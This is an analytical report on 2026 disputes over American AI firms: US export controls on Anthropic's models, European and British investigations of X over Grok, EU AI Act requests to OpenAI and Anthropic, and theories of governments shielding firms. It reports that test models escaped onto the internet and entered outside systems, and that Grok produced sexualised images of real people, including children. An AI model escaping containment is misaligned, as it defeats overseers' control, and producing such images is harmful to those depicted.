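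Another difficulty is that most foreign customers never receive the model. They send questions to a data centre, where a computer runs the model and sends back answers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have that power yet. Even China's proposed export controls on AI would not cover online use.

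The regulation that Lutnick cited also covers the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that models with these hacking abilities might pose that risk, but it hardly explains why Canadians would need a licence. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The controls ended less than three weeks after they began, so the courts may never rule on them.

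Anthropic complied with the letter and did not dispute that governments should be able to stop an unsafe release. It wanted them to do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Allies ask for access

European governments objected to losing access to the models, and hardly any argued that the models were too dangerous to release. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, acknowledged serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Washington also complains that Europe's digital rules are discriminatory. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation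 on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*).

The timing was especially frustrating for Brussels because Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation. The Commission now had to raise the matter with the White House. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

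In France, presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and other politicians called for more support for Mistral. By contrast, Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate. Both reactions appear in AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

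This lobbying was directed at the American government, not Anthropic, and its aim was to loosen the restrictions. It had little visible effect. Amodei met Trump at the G7 summit in France in mid-June, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security, but the exemptions of 26 June went only to American organisations. Europeans regained access to Fable on the same day as everyone else, once Anthropic had its new filter and had made its promises. The filter and promises probably mattered more than the diplomacy.

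AI Frontiers also expected the short-term damage to Europe to be small. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable for most purposes and remained available, and free models were only months behind. Anthropic was therefore not a dominant AI firm that summer, at least outside cybersecurity. If there had been no substitute for Fable, European governments would presumably have pushed much harder.

### Security, leverage or improvisation

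The official explanation is security. Kessler told Congress that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's assessment of the risks. He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. The general worry was reasonable, since Anthropic itself considers Mythos 5 better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

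The evidence about Fable in particular looks weaker. Anthropic tested eight other models, some of them much less capable, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration code as Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, it is odd that the government restricted Fable but not GPT-5.5. AI Frontiers suggests that Washington may have wanted to stop Fable's release to everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were available. No federal law provides a more direct way to recall a model.

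The dispute with the Pentagon led some observers to suspect that the administration was singling Anthropic out. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company had refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and few investors want shares in a company whose best product the government can shut down at short notice.

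Still, if the administration was using the letter as leverage in the Pentagon dispute, it gained nothing, since none of Anthropic's four promises concerns autonomous weapons or surveillance. The letter may have been more useful for making companies cooperate with government testing. When a congressman asked how Washington could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

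Chatham House's explanation, that the policy was volatile and improvised, fits the details best. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let the government test powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used a compulsory order against a model that government testers had already helped to examine. The order cut off the NSA and many of the companies that were using Mythos to secure their software, and two weeks later Lutnick had to start exempting people. Members of Congress from both parties complained that the bureau relied on case-by-case action.

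Improvisation does not rule out the other explanations. A real fear of hacking probably prompted the decision, and officials who already distrusted Anthropic may have been quicker to assume the worst. Lin's finding of retaliation covers only events in February and March, and nobody has produced comparable evidence about June.

### OpenAI's limits and the September pact

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos, OpenAI announced that only a small group of partners would get its new GPT-5.6 models at first. It limited access at the government's request and shared the partners' names with officials. The company called the arrangement a short-term step and said it did not want government reviews of access to become the norm.

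OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon the same day Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic, so the June limits on OpenAI are some evidence against the idea that Washington only restricts companies it dislikes. But the government made a request of OpenAI before release, whereas it gave Anthropic a binding order afterwards. OpenAI also had good reason to agree, having just seen a competitor lose its best models for two weeks.

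On 29 September, the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House pledge to keep their AI in check, four days after the appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the pledge has no legal force. By contrast, the EU can fine the same companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking its AI rules.

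Washington restricted Anthropic less in September than in June, when the company needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Fable. The restrictions eased because Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement before the pact. The pact itself added little, since Anthropic had already promised early testing in June and companies face no penalty under the pact for breaking the new pledge. Any pressure to comply comes from the possibility that the Commerce Department will send another letter.

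## European and British action against American AI developers

In June 2026 European officials complained that they could no longer use Anthropic's best models. Four months later the European Commission was demanding information from the company about how it keeps its models secure. By then foreign authorities had spent most of the year investigating another American developer, whose model Grok, built into Elon Musk's social network X, had produced sexualised images of real people. American officials warned Britain not to ban X, and the Justice Department reportedly refused to help French prosecutors. It is less clear how the American government reacted when the Commission turned to Anthropic and OpenAI.

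### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users could reply to a photo and tell Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Some of the people pictured were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images within days (LexisNexis, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the group's figure of 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

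The group extrapolated both numbers from a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million, so the figure for children rests on only about a hundred images. That figure could be far off, though hardly by enough to make the problem small. Imran Ahmed, who heads the group, was one of the five people the State Department had barred from the United States a few weeks earlier.

X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers. It then announced further restrictions under pressure from European regulators, but a Commission official was not convinced by the changes (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*). Reuters reporters found that Grok would still make such images even when they told it the person had not consented (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)).

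### Three investigations, no decision yet

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened its investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent this, and remove such content quickly. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment firms to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it in Britain.

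The Act regulates platforms more than the models behind them. According to the database Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI, the Musk company that develops Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Ofcom can therefore investigate whether X protected its users from the images, but not whether xAI should have released a model that would make them.

In October Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of its investigation into X to concentrate on illegal content. It had found that accounts without age checks could sometimes see pornography on X, and X had fixed the fault, which Ofcom did not directly connect with the reports about Grok. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding, which X would have the right to answer before any final decision.

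The European Commission ordered X in early January to keep its internal documents about Grok, then opened a formal investigation on 26 January. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to study and reduce the risks their services create. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers whether X did this for Grok and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before adding features that greatly changed those risks.

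Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. X might argue that Grok is a separate service, but if the Commission accepted that, any platform could leave its riskiest feature out of its assessment.

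The Commission had still not decided the case by early December. Its previous X case took two years, so this is not unusually slow. There is no direct evidence that American pressure has delayed the decision. Meanwhile, EU legislators had amended the AI Act to ban AI "nudification" tools, and the ban took effect in December.

The French case is criminal and could lead to prison sentences as well as fines. On 3 February police searched X's Paris office with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, and prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning. Besides the images, the suspected offences include the chatbot's posts denying the Holocaust and the boosting of far-right content (Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026)). Musk did not attend the voluntary interview in April.

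### Warnings to Britain

British ministers said in January that they would support Ofcom if it tried to have X blocked. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, replied that she would introduce a bill to sanction Prime Minister Keir Starmer and Britain if that happened. Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, told the British channel GB News that "nothing is off the table" on free speech. She said America would wait to see what Ofcom did before deciding how to respond.

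Neither woman could have carried out such a threat alone. Luna would have needed a majority in both houses of Congress, and Rogers named no measure. The administration also appeared divided. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, told The Guardian that Vice President JD Vance had agreed with him that the images were unacceptable. If Lammy's account of this private conversation is accurate, Vance disliked what Grok had done while his colleagues warned Britain about the possible punishment.

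Americans can dislike fake nudes and still object to blocking X, because a block would also cut millions of British users off from legal posts. That objection is much weaker against a fine or an order to fix the image tool.

The effect of the warnings is unclear. Britain did not block X, but Ofcom can seek a block only in the most serious cases of continuing failure to comply, and X began changing Grok within days. The investigation went ahead. X made its concessions while American officials were defending it, presumably because it feared losing users, advertisers and its place in the app stores.

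### Refusing to help France

The Justice Department went further against France. It told French authorities that it would not assist their investigation of X, The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026. The department reportedly argued that France was using criminal law to regulate a forum for free expression, contrary to the US First Amendment.

The people who made decisions at X and xAI are presumably in the United States, as is much of the evidence about how they made them. French police cannot question witnesses or seize servers there, so they depend on American officials to do it for them under a treaty. Such treaties normally let a government refuse a request that would harm its essential interests. Without American help, French prosecutors can still use what they found in Paris and what users saw on X, and they can charge someone who stays outside France. But a French conviction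 of Musk would have little effect while he remained in the United States.

The administration reportedly withheld legal cooperation in this case, whereas members of Congress had threatened to limit it with Britain in the dispute over Apple's encryption. The refusal, like the visa bans, was far easier to carry out than a tariff, and it is better evidence of shielding than the warnings to Britain.

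But the refusal covered the whole French investigation, which had begun in 2025 over X's algorithms, long before the sexualised images appeared. An American official could have thought the inquiry into Grok reasonable and still refused because of the rest. The French accusations also involved both Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France but protected speech in the United States, and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, which both countries punish.

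In September the Justice Department also asked to intervene on Musk's side in the EU court cases that he and X had brought against the Commission's fine of December 2025 (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The fine has nothing to do with Grok, and in July the Commission had accepted X's proposals for fixing the breaches (Le Courrier du Vietnam, *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). The court may reject the department's request, since it refused to let the United States intervene in the Apple tax case.

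In July, the department had also intervened in a domestic lawsuit on behalf of Musk's xAI, which civil rights groups had sued over gas turbines that it allegedly runs without a permit to power a data centre (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Some of the protection X receives may therefore reflect Musk's improved relations with Trump more than a general policy on AI developers.

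### American states pursue the same conduct

While the State Department was warning Britain, American states were also acting against xAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January, two days after Ofcom, and on 16 January sent the company a letter demanding that it stop producing the images. A week later, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI, asking it to do more to prevent such images.

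Most state attorneys general are elected, and they do not answer to the president, so their action is weak evidence of what the White House wanted. Trump had signed an order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but the federal law it proposed to replace them would not have overridden state child-safety rules.

Congress was also strengthening the law against such images, as Quartz observed when Brussels opened its case. The Senate had just passed a bill, without opposition, to let people sue those who make sexual deepfakes of them. In May 2025, Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without the person's consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The removal requirement took effect only in May 2026, after the scandal.

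American officials objected to foreign governments punishing an American platform, or shutting it off, over what its users and its chatbot had posted. They were not protecting a right to make these images, because American law already treated these images much as European law did. Of the four possible responses to foreign pressure, this looks most like shielding a company abroad while restraining it at home, except that the federal government did most of the shielding and the states did most of the restraining.

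### What the Commission can do under the AI Act

British and EU regulators had to approach Grok through X because the laws they were using apply to platforms. The EU's AI Act applies to the developers of general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. These developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and follow EU copyright law.

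The Act adds duties for the most powerful models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information from a developer and punish a refusal (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the answers are inadequate, or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, using its own staff or outside experts. It can then require the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model in the EU or withdraw it.

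The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

A company that earns €10 billion a year therefore risks up to €300 million. One that earns €100 million risks €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The research group Epoch AI counted 12 developers that had probably trained models above the threshold, so the unit had three people for each. They have to check companies that employ hundreds of specialists and know their own models far better. The Commission can hire outside experts, which helps, but it will probably still have to rely heavily on what developers tell it.

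### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026 both companies disclosed that models under test had escaped onto the internet and entered the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The German news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

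Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said that day that the first requests under the Act had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether a model runs in an environment it cannot escape. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

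On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would say only that the office had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the main legal difficulty, which is whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Legislators wanted laboratories to be able to experiment without first completing paperwork meant for products. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think they fall outside the Act, and the companies could reasonably argue the same.

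The Commission can answer that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development. That wording would mean little if everything a developer did before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this view, the offence would be poor risk management by a company already subject to the Act, with the escape as evidence.

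Which models were involved also matters. Stan describes one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If a model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, its developer could hardly claim that it was still only a research project, though the developer might claim this about a modified version built for the test. The claim is stronger for a model that nobody outside the company could use.

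The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Legislators were thinking of planned trials, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic system on patients. It would stretch the wording to include an accident in which a model breaks into a real company's computers, even though that happens outside the laboratory.

The Commission's reading seems better when applied to companies that already sell powerful models in the EU, since a model's harm to an outsider is the same whether or not the model was on sale. But a court would have to reconcile two passages that do not fit together well, and nobody has tested either. A company that wants to avoid a precedent has good reason to settle.

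### Does the Act burden American companies unfairly?

In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for ITIF, the think tank that also opposes the Digital Markets Act, Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies will bear most of the cost of compliance. They supply most of the general-purpose models and many of the "high-risk" systems, such as those used in health care and policing. Of the 12 developers above the threshold, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of Europe's chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%, so in Nagrath's view Chinese developers face no comparable burden and can spend the money they save on catching up.

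Nagrath also objects to fines based on worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business had annualised revenue of about $13 billion. The Act's highest penalty, for banned practices such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, is 7% of turnover. For Microsoft that would be $19.7 billion, more than its whole AI business earned. The limit for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models is 3%, or about $8.5 billion, which is still 65% of Microsoft's AI revenue. The objection hardly applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little except AI.

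The Act's maximum fines are uneven because they depend on worldwide revenue. If two developers each earn €1 billion in the EU and one earns another €9 billion elsewhere, its maximum fine is €300 million and the other's is €30 million, even if they do the same harm to Europeans. American companies are more likely to face the higher maximum. EU privacy and competition law set their limits in the same way, because a penalty that ignored most of a company's income might not deter it. The Commission will probably charge much less than the maximum, judging by its small fines under the Digital Markets Act.

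Most of Nagrath's figures show that American companies lead the market, but as with digital taxes, leading the market is not the same as facing discrimination. The charge of discrimination is weaker here than against the Digital Markets Act, because a wider mix of companies has to comply. Four of the 12 developers above the AI Act's threshold are neither American nor European, and Mistral, the French developer, has to follow the same rules. A company that earns less than €500 million also risks a larger share of its turnover than a very large American company does. The high-risk rules, which account for much of Nagrath's argument, mostly do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed them until December 2027.

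The Commission answers that the Act applies to every company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. In September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier defended the fine on X, saying that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens. Regnier was talking about the Digital Services Act, but the Commission would no doubt defend the AI Act in the same way. The Commission still has to show that it follows this principle in practice. If it fines OpenAI and Anthropic but never pursues a Chinese developer whose models Europeans download, the complaint will become more convincing, even if the reason is that American companies have more customers and offices in Europe.

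### How Washington has reacted

American officials opposed the Act well before the Commission could enforce it. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That spring the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing a draft of the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the rules on general-purpose models. The letter became public only because Bloomberg reported it.

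Accounts of the October requests and the expected investigations focus on Brussels and the two companies, and contain little about the American government. This is weak evidence that Washington has held back, because diplomats may have complained in private again. Still, an American outburst over OpenAI like the one over Google's fine in July would have been hard to miss.

The Commission has not fined anyone, and a request for documents places little burden on a company. But American officials had warned Britain over Grok before Ofcom reached any finding. The American responses may differ because British ministers were openly discussing a ban, while the Commission has not threatened to take ChatGPT or Claude off the market. Requests about test environments also don't raise the free-speech objections that American politicians had used to defend X against Britain, France and the Commission.

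Concern in the United States about the same incidents may also matter. The administration barred foreigners from Anthropic's models over security in June and had the heads of both developers sign a safety pledge in September, so it would be awkward for it to call Europe's questions unfair. But a similar contradiction did not stop it from attacking the fine on Google's advertising business.

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic could make officials slow to defend that company. The quarrel cannot explain their silence about OpenAI, which supplies the Pentagon and received the same kind of request, unless they saw no way to defend OpenAI without also helping Anthropic.

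The companies may also not have asked for help. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that wants European governments and banks to trust its models has reason to answer questions about an escape and little reason to have Trump threaten a tariff on its behalf. That could change if the Commission proposes a large fine or tries to restrict a model.

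## What separates the cases of shielding from the cases of restraint

American officials warned Britain over Grok, but they have said almost nothing in public about the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The table lists all the cases side by side to show whether any one factor explains such differences.

| Firm | Source of pressure | Demand | Home government's tool | Did the pressure ease? | Restraint by the home government |
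|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta and others | Canada, India | Digital taxes | Section 301 cases, tariff threats, broken-off talks | Yes, both withdrew their taxes | Monopoly cases |
| Google, Meta and others | Britain, France and other European countries | Digital taxes | Section 301 cases, tariff threats | No | Monopoly cases |
| Google, Apple, Meta, X | European Commission | Fines, product changes | Tariff threats, visa bans | Some delays, no fine withdrawn | Monopoly cases, except against X |
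| Apple | Britain | Access to encrypted data | Threats to intelligence and evidence sharing | Partly; a narrower order followed | Monopoly case, unrelated to encryption |
| Huawei | United States, Canada | Extradition of an executive, loss of chip supplies | Detention of two Canadians, trade measures | Executive freed, chip controls kept | None visible |
| ByteDance | United States | Sale of TikTok | Export licence for the algorithm | Partly; it kept the algorithm and 19.9% | Licence rules, state board seat |
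| Ant, Alibaba | None visible | None | None | Does not apply | Share sale halted, fines |
| Didi | United States | Disclosure, audit access | None in time | Only after Didi had delisted | App removed, fine |
| Manus | United States | Limits on investment in Chinese AI | None | No; Manus moved to Singapore | Sale to Meta reversed |
| NSO | WhatsApp, US Commerce Department | Documents, damages, blacklisting | Seizure of files, lobbying | Some secrets kept, blacklisting remained | Shorter list of export countries |
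| Anthropic | None visible | None | None | Does not apply | Pentagon exclusion, export licence |
| X, xAI | Britain, EU, France | Curbs on Grok, criminal evidence | Warnings, refusal of legal help | No, investigations continue | Mostly by American states |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | European Commission | Information about security | None visible | No | Limits on access to new models |

Twelve of the thirteen rows include some restraint, so restraint clearly doesn't rule out shielding. Only Huawei's home government defended its firm without visibly limiting it. Shielding varies more. Ant, Alibaba and Anthropic faced no foreign pressure when their own governments acted against them. That leaves eleven rows with foreign pressure, and the home government shielded the firm in eight of them. The exceptions are Didi, Manus, and OpenAI and Anthropic in their dealings with Brussels.

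Some of these entries may soon be out of date. In late November 2026 Politico expected further American trade investigations, including one into "digital discrimination", according to Raw Story.

### The foreign demand and the government behind it

The financial cost to firms explains only some of the cases. Trump complains mostly about money, which suggests that home governments would fight taxes and fines but tolerate measures meant to protect users. Canada's digital tax fits this explanation, as does the quiet over OpenAI and Anthropic, which have so far had to answer questions but not pay anything. But both American parties objected to Britain's order to Apple, even though Britain asked for no money and said it was protecting the public. The fine on X is also hard to explain this way, because it was the smallest of the six European fines but drew one of the angriest responses.

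The type of demand seems to influence the choice of tool. Washington has mostly answered taxes and fines with tariff threats. When Britain wanted data and France wanted evidence, American politicians and officials instead used intelligence and legal cooperation as their tools. This makes sense because a government that controls the evidence can obstruct a foreign investigation without involving importers.

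Another possible explanation is that governments defend their firms against weaker countries but give way to stronger ones. Israel could hardly threaten the United States with trade retaliation, so it cut its list of export countries instead. China's response also fits, since it jailed two Canadians rather than two Americans over a case that American prosecutors had brought.

Relative strength better explains who wins a dispute than whether a government shields its firms. The balance of power between the United States and the European Union was the same in July 2026, when Trump threatened the EU over Google's fine, as in October, when the EU questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the American response differed. Canada, which depends heavily on the American market, dropped its tax within two days of Trump's threat, while Britain kept its own. Even a weak government can shield a firm if it acts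 discreetly, as Israel did when it seized NSO's files.

### The firm's standing at home

A government might also defend firms it regards as assets and restrain those it regards as rivals for power. Many observers drew this explanation from the Chinese cases, and comparing Huawei with Ant supports it. Huawei was building equipment that Beijing wanted, while Ant was taking over much of the lending business and its founder had publicly mocked the regulators.

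Anthropic does not fit this pattern. The Pentagon threatened to force the company to supply Claude, and the National Security Agency was using Mythos when the Commerce Department's order shut it off. American officials plainly thought Anthropic's models were valuable, and that was part of why they wanted more control over them.

The explanation also becomes circular if the only evidence that Beijing saw Alibaba as a rival is that Beijing fined it. A fair test needs evidence from before the dispute, such as government contracts, official plans or speeches. Such evidence is easy to find for Huawei, but it is harder to say what Beijing thought of Didi before its New York listing.

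A simpler explanation is that a firm's treatment depends on its leader's personal standing with the government. Jack Ma criticised the regulators and lost the share sale days later. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, and Hegseth blacklisted his company. Musk's improved relations with Trump may help explain why the Justice Department took X's side in court.

Political favour does not reliably protect a firm. OpenAI was on good enough terms with the administration to win Pentagon work on the day Anthropic lost its own, yet the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and no American official visibly defended the company in October. Trump congratulated Google's Sundar Pichai at a White House dinner in September 2025, and the Justice Department asked for the sale of Google's AdX the next day. Favour may affect how harshly or how soon a government acts, but it can change within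 weeks, as Amodei's standing did in June 2026.

### Courts and agencies outside the leader's control

Some of the contradictions disappear if "the home government" is several institutions. State attorneys general pursued xAI while the State Department was warning Britain. Judges heard the monopoly cases against Google regardless of what the White House thought of European fines.

Independent institutions help explain how a country can defend a firm and restrain it at the same time, but not why a leader would choose to restrain one. They do not explain the restraint of Anthropic, because Hegseth and Lutnick both answer to the president, and Judge Rita Lin lifted part of the restraint. They do not explain Alibaba's case either, since Chinese regulators do not act independently of the Communist Party's leaders. They only partly explain Google's, because the Justice Department is part of the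 executive branch.

### What earlier research found about mines, oil wells and factories

Governments were quarrelling over each other's companies long before the internet. In 1965, Raymond Vernon, a Harvard scholar, began coordinating a research project on multinationals that covered 187 of the biggest American ones. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) says that his first book on the subject, *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), presented the project's main results. Vernon argued that a foreign subsidiary obeys the law of the country where it operates but also takes orders from a parent company under another government, so each government can use the company to reach into the other's territory. *Sovereignty@Bay* (Kobrin, 2009) shows that this claim was narrower than the prediction many people infer from the book's title, that the nation-state would end.

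Most of the evidence from that period concerns American overreach. Kobrin cites one count in which 12 of 16 conflicts among Atlantic countries over multinationals came from American attempts to enforce the Trading with the Enemy Act abroad. In the mid-1960s, for example, the US Treasury tried to stop the French subsidiary of Fruehauf, an American trailer maker, from supplying trailers bound for China. A French court put the subsidiary under a temporary administrator, who carried out the contract.

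Vernon's argument fits technology firms well. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cut off users in Europe through a company in San Francisco, much as the Treasury had tried to do through Fruehauf. Britain's order to Apple worked in the opposite direction, using Apple's presence in Britain to reach customers in Apple's own country. This is easier with an online service than with a trailer factory.

Another of Vernon's ideas, the obsolescing bargain, needs more adjustment. A mining company loses bargaining power once it has built a mine, because it can't take the mine away. Apple could withdraw an encryption feature from Britain almost at once, so it was less exposed to this problem. But a company that leaves a market still loses its customers there, and most large platforms have stayed in Europe. Vernon also says little about which firms a home government will defend.

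In *Defending the National Interest* (1978), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that the American government has aims of its own and does not simply serve business. He drew on case studies of American investments in oil, copper, rubber and other raw materials. The most useful cases are those in which officials and companies wanted different things. Krasner found that officials generally put broad foreign policy aims, especially resisting communism, above secure supplies, and secure supplies above greater competition and lower prices.

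The combination of shielding and restraint dates back at least to 1954. In June of that year, the CIA helped overthrow a Guatemalan government that had taken land from United Fruit, an American banana company. Within days, the Justice Department sued United Fruit as a monopoly.

Krasner's argument about the United States fits China and Israel at least as well. Beijing reversed the sale of Manus against the wishes of its founders, and Israel turned down a sale of Pegasus to Ukraine to avoid upsetting Russia. Krasner's view that business found the White House harder to influence than Congress is weaker, because the White House now seems to be one of the first places a technology company looks for help. In 2025, Meta threatened to take its complaint about Brussels directly to Trump.

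Noel Maurer, an economic historian, gives companies a larger role in *The Empire Trap* (2013). He argues that from the 1890s onwards, investors were repeatedly able to draw reluctant American presidents into disputes over mines, plantations and oil fields, because they could stir up opposition at home if a president refused. Maurer compared investors' compensation with the value of the property they had lost, and found that American intervention usually got them a good settlement. Presidents escaped this pressure only when investors could insure against expropriation and take foreign governments to arbitration.

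The events of July 2026 resemble Maurer's mechanism but differ from it in three ways. The 25 members of Congress whose letter Foo reported had asked for trade investigations by 21 July, and Trump announced one on 24 July. But nobody had to drag Trump into the dispute, since the memorandum promising to defend American firms was already 17 months old. Google could also appeal to the EU courts, and by Maurer's logic a legal remedy should have made the president's help less necessary. Finally, Maurer's investors often lost a whole business, while the July fine cost Google about one day's revenue and the company carried on trading.

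### The fines that Washington let pass

The high share of shielding cases, eight out of eleven, may mostly reflect which disputes people notice. Suppose foreign governments take 40 actions against American firms and Washington fights ten of them. If a researcher hears about all ten fights but only five of the 30 actions that Washington ignored, Washington will appear to defend its firms two times out of three, when the true rate is one in four.

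The best-known quiet case is the €1.2 billion privacy fine that Ireland's data protection authority imposed on Meta on 22 May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The authority also ordered Meta to stop the transfers. It had not wanted to impose a fine, but a board of all the EU's privacy regulators overruled it (Meyer, 2023, *Facebook owner Meta hit with record $1.3 billion privacy fine*). The Biden administration threatened no tariffs over the Irish fine, although it was six times as large as the one the European Commission imposed on Meta in April 2025, which the Trump White House called extortion.

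American groups encouraged the administration to respond. A statement from ITIF (2023) urged it to "stand up to the unwarranted harassment of American companies" and, if necessary, retaliate against European services. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) objected that Meta had acted in good faith and that the two sides had already agreed on a solution.

A third agreement on data transfers between the EU and the United States explains much of the calm. The EU's highest court had struck down the first two, in 2015 and 2020, because American intelligence agencies could get at Europeans' data too easily. Meta could do nothing about the National Security Agency, so the EU was asking Washington to fix its own law. In October 2022 Biden signed an executive order that changed some surveillance practices, as part of the new agreement. The Commission approved the agreement in July 2023, about three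 months before the order for Meta to stop transfers was due to take effect.

The United States did shield Meta, in a way. The fine stood, subject to appeal, but Meta could keep sending data across the Atlantic, which probably mattered more to it. A search for tariff threats would miss this case. Quiet cases can mislead because in some the government accepted the foreign pressure, while in others its diplomacy succeeded.

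Other privacy fines drew even less attention. Axios (2023) mentions fines of €746 million for Amazon in 2021 and $414 million for Meta in January 2023, the latter for making users agree to personalised advertising. According to Quartz, Ireland had fined Meta about €1.3 billion in total between 2021 and the record fine. Those Meta fines, the record fine and Amazon's fine total about €3.2 billion, roughly 70% of what the Commission fined American companies from April 2025 to July 2026, when its fines drew much more attention. None of these privacy fines led to a Section 301 case.

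The change of president accounts for some of the difference. Zhao Yongsheng, an economist in Beijing, told 冯 that under Obama and Biden the two sides had a tacit understanding about fines, to keep relations stable. This is hard to verify, and the Obama administration did protest over Apple's Irish taxes, but it is consistent with how little happened in 2021 and 2023.

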